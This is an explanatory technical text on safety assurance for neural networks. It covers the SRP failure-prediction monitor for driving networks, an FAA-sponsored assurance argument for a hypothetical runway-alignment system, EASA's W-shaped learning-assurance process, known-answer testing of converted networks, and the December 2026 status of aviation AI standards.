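Engineers who want a warning of an imminent failure may not need words. In *SRP* (2026), Liang, Lou and colleagues read a driving network's internal state directly. They used three networks, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, that keep separate lists of numbers for surrounding road users, the car itself and the road layout. The researchers left the driving networks unchanged and trained a small add-on that gives each item in these lists a risk score, using a simple weighted sum. It then combines the scores ℓ₁ to ℓₙ into one:

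overall score = log[(e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂ + … + e^ℓₙ)/*n*]

This formula keeps many low scores from masking one dangerous object. If nine objects score 0 and one scores 5, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the formula gives about 2.8.

To train the add-on, the researchers let each network drive in a simulator and marked the two seconds before every collision, red-light or stop-sign violation, or departure from the route. They compared its scores with those of simpler monitors on 44 test routes. The best of the simpler monitors, temporal consistency, checks for sudden changes in the car's recent plans and controls. The table gives the probability that a moment shortly before a failure gets a higher risk score than a moment with no failure ahead. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

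| Driving network | Internal state (SRP) | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 83% | 72% |
| UniAD | 87% | 75% |
| VAD | 85% | 81% |

The add-on needs at most 2.7 per cent of the driving network's computing time, and it still worked on new simulated routes without retraining.

SRP is less impressive as an alarm, which needs a threshold that engineers set in advance. With such a threshold on DriveTransformer, SRP warned of 44 per cent of the failures, while temporal consistency warned of 60 per cent and had slightly fewer false alarms. SRP did better on the other two networks. Its false-alarm rate on DriveTransformer was 5.2 per cent, or about three minutes of every hour of trouble-free driving, which would be far too much for a car that brakes whenever the alarm sounds.

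When SRP did warn on DriveTransformer, the warning came 1.4 seconds before the failure on average. A car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop with hard braking, so the warnings could prevent some collisions if the car reacted at once.

SRP gives separate scores for road users, the car and the road layout. Liang and colleagues caution that these scores reflect associations, not causes. To test whether the scores explain the risk, engineers could restate the main score behind an alarm as a claim, such as "the risk comes from the cyclist", then erase the cyclist from the images and check whether the estimated risk falls.

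## A runway-alignment network under aviation approval rules

Tests and proofs like those described so far each cover part of a learned component's behaviour. In civil aviation, before equipment flies, an authority decides whether they together cover enough of it. Existing aviation software rules suit learned components badly, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored engineers at GE to try an alternative on an example.

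*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. The system could help if the pilots were incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

### Three cameras and three networks

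The system has a camera on the aircraft's nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own neural network through a filter that should reject images unlike the training data. Like TaxiNet, each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Only one of the system's two versions lets a person override the autopilot.

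Paul and colleagues assume that a failure of either version could be catastrophic, which in aviation means multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The system therefore gets design assurance level (DAL) A, the strictest of the levels that determine how much evidence a developer must produce. They chose such a severe case to test their method harder. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) had earlier applied the method to a flight recorder's backup battery, where a failure would have only minor effects.

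The network itself is real, public and very small. Before it runs, other software prepares each image:

1. Crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. Shrink the image to 128 × 256 grey pixels.
3. Divide it into 128 square boxes and replace each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels.
4. Shift the brightness so that the average value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This leaves 8 × 16 numbers, the same format TinyTaxiNet uses. The network's developers trained five versions on images from a flight simulator, one for each of four conditions and one for all four together. The scores below are squared errors that combine distance and angle, so lower is better.

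| Training images | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues use the version trained on all four conditions. It is the best of the five versions at night, but its night score is still four to six times worse than its daytime scores.

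An approver could do little with these numbers. They mix metres with degrees, so they don't show how far off the centreline the aircraft might be. They are also averages, so a network with small errors on every image can score the same as a far more dangerous one with rare, large errors. If the angle were always right, a score of 3.7 could come from a distance error of 1.9 metres on every image, or from an error of 19 metres on one image in a hundred and none on the rest.

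The images also come from a single simulated runway and a camera on the right wing, so the scores don't measure how the network performs with the other two cameras. Even if the network had passed on all 26,396 test images and the images were independent, the 3/*n* bound would only limit failures to about one image in 8,800.

### From aircraft hazards to training data

The hazard assessment follows normal aviation practice. At each level of the system, engineers consider what would happen if each function stopped or gave wrong results without warning.

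| Level | The function stops | The function gives wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No steering to left or right | Incorrect steering |
| The three camera channels together | No estimates from any channel | Dangerously misleading estimates |
| One network | The filter rejects an unfamiliar image, so there is no estimate | Ordinary noise, tilt or stretching in the image leads to a wrong estimate |

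Paul and colleagues class all six as catastrophic and note that the list is not exhaustive. They also count any wrong estimate that could contribute to a hazard at a higher level of the system, even if the image was ordinary. Unlike a bug in ordinary code, such an error is expected now and then from a trained network, so the rest of the system has to tolerate it.

They then write example requirements, which run from the aircraft down to the network:

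- **System:** the camera channels compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing.
- **High-level software:** the network computes this angle when it receives a filtered image.
- **Low-level software:** the training data include altered images that cover every known, non-malicious variation that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions.
- **Flight management system:** it announces a failure when the estimates from all three channels disagree for ten cycles in a row.

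In conventional software, a low-level requirement describes the algorithm in enough detail for a programmer to write it. Here the requirement describes the training data, because the training program produces the algorithm. The word "known" weakens this requirement, because a training set could meet it and still leave out something nobody had thought of, such as the shadow that misled TaxiNet.

The two requirements above it are too vague to test. Neither states a required accuracy, so nobody could say whether an estimate that is 2 degrees off complies, and neither mentions the distance from the centreline. Paul and colleagues describe the low-level requirement as notional and leave its quality outside their scope. That is reasonable for a study of method, but an approver would have to return these requirements for revision.

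### Intent, correctness and innocuity

According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the FAA began work in 2016 on a minimal set of properties that would be enough to certify any product. The result was the three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely capture the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
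- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact.

The white paper points out that these properties are too abstract to use alone. Paul and colleagues refine each one into an argument whose premises the developer must support with evidence, but they don't prescribe what that evidence should be. The table below outlines the premises and the main support each would have in the runway system.

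| Property | Premise | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and checkable | Review by the customer, the engineers and the authority |
| Intent | The training data fit the foreseeable conditions and contain no wrong or malicious samples | Checks on the data, and an assumption that people foresaw the right conditions |
| Intent | The network runs only on the kind of image it was meant for | Architecture: the input filter |
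| Correctness | The training process and the data for the final tests meet their own requirements | Records and checks on the data |
| Correctness | The trained network, and the version on the aircraft, meet the requirements | Tests |
| Innocuity | Engineers have identified every way the component could contribute to a hazard | Analysis, and an assumption that the list is complete |
| Innocuity | A requirement on the component or on the system after it deals with each one | Architecture: three channels and a comparison |

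The whole argument also assumes that someone else has verified the flight management system and the software that prepares the images. The final tests must use data that the developers have kept separate from the training data.

Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show for a network. Engineers can find and remove lines of ordinary code that no requirement needs, but they can't do the same with weights. Paul and colleagues therefore argue by contradiction that if engineers have listed and dealt with every way the component could cause harm, no harmful part can remain. The logic is sound, but it depends on the list being complete, which they concede is hard to prove for a system like this in the real world.

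The system relies heavily on its three channels because a single network cannot detect errors in its own estimate. Suppose the aircraft is actually 0.2 metres right of the centreline, and the flight management system treats estimates within 0.5 metres of each other as agreeing.

| Estimates from the three channels, in metres | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | Use them; all are nearly right |
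| 0.2, 0.3, 4.0 | Ignore the third |
| 0.2, 2.5, −3.0 | Announce a failure after ten cycles |
| 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | Nothing, because all three agree |

The last row is the dangerous case, and it is plausible because three networks with similar training are likely to make errors on the same images, such as a runway at night or a crossing where the markings disappear from every camera at once. Comparison with a source other than a camera, such as satellite positioning, would be better protection. The design lets the flight management system use other sensors, but the example requirement compares only the three channels.

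An announcement also helps only if someone can act on it. In the version without a person, the aircraft needs an automatic response, and none of the example requirements describes one. The delay before the announcement also matters, but Paul and colleagues do not give the length of a cycle. At one image per second, the rate in the training data, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second could cover close to 500 metres before the announcement. At 20 images per second, it would cover 25 metres.

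The three channels are meant as a simple illustration. The open questions are how to define an unusual image so that the filter can reject it, how to put a failure probability on a network, how to test whether a dataset is representative, and how to detect failures in operation. Several of the argument's premises depend on the answers. The argument is useful because it shows an approver exactly where evidence is missing, but much of that evidence does not yet exist for a system this critical.

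### Full code coverage from one image

Developers of airborne software normally follow the DO-178C standard. They test the code against its requirements and measure structural coverage to find code that those tests never run. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The measure works because unwanted behaviour in ordinary code usually has its own lines of code. If a programmer had left a secret master password in a login check, no test based on the requirements would run the branch that accepts it. The coverage report would show that the branch had not run, and someone would ask what it was for.

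The code for a neural network has almost no branches. It computes every neuron the same way, as a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so the only decision is whether the sum is positive. A single image makes some sums positive and others negative, so one test can run every line and take both sides of that decision. Structural coverage is then 100 per cent, even by the level A standard, but the tester has learned nothing about how the network handles other images. A network that steers off the runway in afternoon shadow runs the same lines as one that doesn't, because the difference is in the weights. Neuron coverage was meant to fill this gap, but the results were poor.

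According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the existing standards fall short because the basis of development has moved from requirements to data.

### The W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has kept the traditional V-shaped procedure and added a second V inside it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the resulting W, which EASA developed with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. The steps are:

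1. Write the requirements for the system and for its learned component.
2. Collect, label and prepare separate datasets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the type of model, the measures of success and the training software.
4. Train candidate models, compare them on the validation data and pick the best.
5. Evaluate that one model on the test data, including how it fails and how well it should do on new data.
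6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Verify the converted version, including its speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. Check independently that the developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
9. Verify the whole system against its requirements.

The first half of the W, up to step 5, gives assurance about the trained model. The second half gives assurance that the version on the aircraft still has the properties established in the first half.

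Step 5 is the weak point for large networks. EASA wants developers to quantify how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data they had. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that EASA acknowledges in its own guidance that bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose for this. The paper proposes comparing a network with a lookup table at every grid point and storing all the deviations, much like the fallback suggested for failed cells in ACAS Xu. It claims that this makes the gap exactly zero, which is correct for the grid. A runway camera has no such table, so its developers have to rely on test images, which cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

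### Known-answer tests for the aircraft's copy

Developers usually train a network on powerful processors with general-purpose software. The aircraft's computer is smaller, and its software has to meet stricter rules. Engineers may rewrite the network in another programming language, store the weights with fewer digits, remove weights that make little difference, or add numbers in another order. Any of these can change the outputs.

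Test vectors work very well here because the expected output is easy to get. The tester runs an image through the trained model, records its estimates, and checks that the aircraft's copy produces the same ones. Engineers call this a known-answer test. Because the trained model serves as the specification, nobody has to decide where the centreline really is. This avoids the oracle problem, which affects nearly every other test of a camera network, and it means the test can use unlabelled images, random noise or extreme values chosen to make the arithmetic overflow.

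The copy of the trained model can be exact or approximate. An exact copy performs the same computation as the original, so the outputs should match to the last digit. Engineers have to fix the number format, the rounding and the order of every addition to achieve this. The test then checks for equality, and any difference is a fault. An approximate copy may differ from the original within a stated tolerance, which lets engineers use smaller and faster arithmetic, but they have to justify the tolerance.

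A first-layer neuron in the runway network shows how rounding adds up. Suppose engineers round every weight to two decimal places, so each is wrong by at most 0.005. The 128 inputs average 0.5, so they add up to 64. The neuron's total can therefore change by at most

0.005 × 64 = 0.32

The errors will mostly cancel, and the real change will usually be much smaller. But later layers can amplify it, so engineers need a limit on the final output.

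That limit should come from what the system can afford. Suppose the requirement is that the estimated distance from the centreline is within 1.00 metre of the true one, and the trained model's largest error on the test images is 0.90 metres. For any image,

error of the copy ≤ error of the trained model + difference between the two

so on those images a tolerance of 0.10 metres keeps the copy within the requirement. The table applies it to three images, with distances in metres to the right of the centreline.

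| Image | True distance | Trained model | Aircraft's copy | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear morning | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.34 | 0.04 | Pass |
| Overcast | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Fail |
| Runway crossing, not in the test data | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 0.01 | Pass |

The copy fails on the overcast image even though its output is closer to the truth than the original's. The failure is still worth reporting, because the conversion changed the network more than it should have, and the next change may be for the worse. Both versions are 3 metres wrong at the crossing, yet the copy passes there. Known-answer tests can show that the copy is faithful, but they give no evidence that the original was correct, which has to come from the first half of the W.

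Test vectors also cover only the inputs that someone tried. For a network this small, engineers could use a verifier like those for ACAS Xu to bound the difference between the two versions' outputs over a whole range of inputs.

It also matters where a known-answer test starts. Paul and colleagues insist that images be prepared identically in training, in testing and on the aircraft, but they leave the preparation to a separate component with its own verification. Suppose the aircraft's software averaged all 256 pixels in each box instead of the 16 brightest. A box with 16 white pixels from the centreline (value 1.0) and 240 dark ones (value 0.2) should become 1.0 but would become 0.25, and the line would nearly vanish. A test that starts from the raw camera image would catch this error, but one that starts from the 8 × 16 numbers would miss it.

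### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

Cima and colleagues give explanations a role both in assuring the learned component and in its interaction with people. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail that suits the situation.

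Engineers, investigators and pilots need different information from the runway system. An engineer wants to know why the night errors are so large, and has weeks to rerun images, cover parts of them and compare the results. An investigator wants the recorded estimates from all three channels. A pilot on the landing roll has a second or two, and mainly needs to know whether the system has lost the centreline and whether to take over. A heat map of important pixels would only distract the pilot. The two estimates are more useful, because the pilot can compare "3 metres right" with the view through the windscreen.

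EASA also wants authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The operator in Tempe had a clear duty to watch the road and failed to do so. Paul and colleagues leave open whether their argument can incorporate explainability at all.

### What the documents cover, and their status in December 2026

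EASA sorts systems by the role people play. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. This scale is separate from the assurance levels (DALs), which reflect criticality. Both versions of the runway system are DAL A, although one is Level 2 and the other Level 3. EASA wants the amount of evidence to rise with the safety risk and with how much people rely on the system.

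EASA's current concept paper, Issue 02, gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Binding rules will come later. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency's first proposed regulation covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that a second will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

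EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation electronics standards, and its American partner, SAE International, are writing the industry standard together. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, according to its slides from that month, EUROCAE and SAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives the end of December.

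| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed; comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's first proposed regulation | Comments closed March 2026; EASA had still to respond in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning | Drafts; publication planned for 30 June 2027 |

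A manufacturer that applied today for approval of a runway network at DAL A would therefore have no finished standard to follow. It would probably have to agree with the authority on what counts as enough evidence for each premise.
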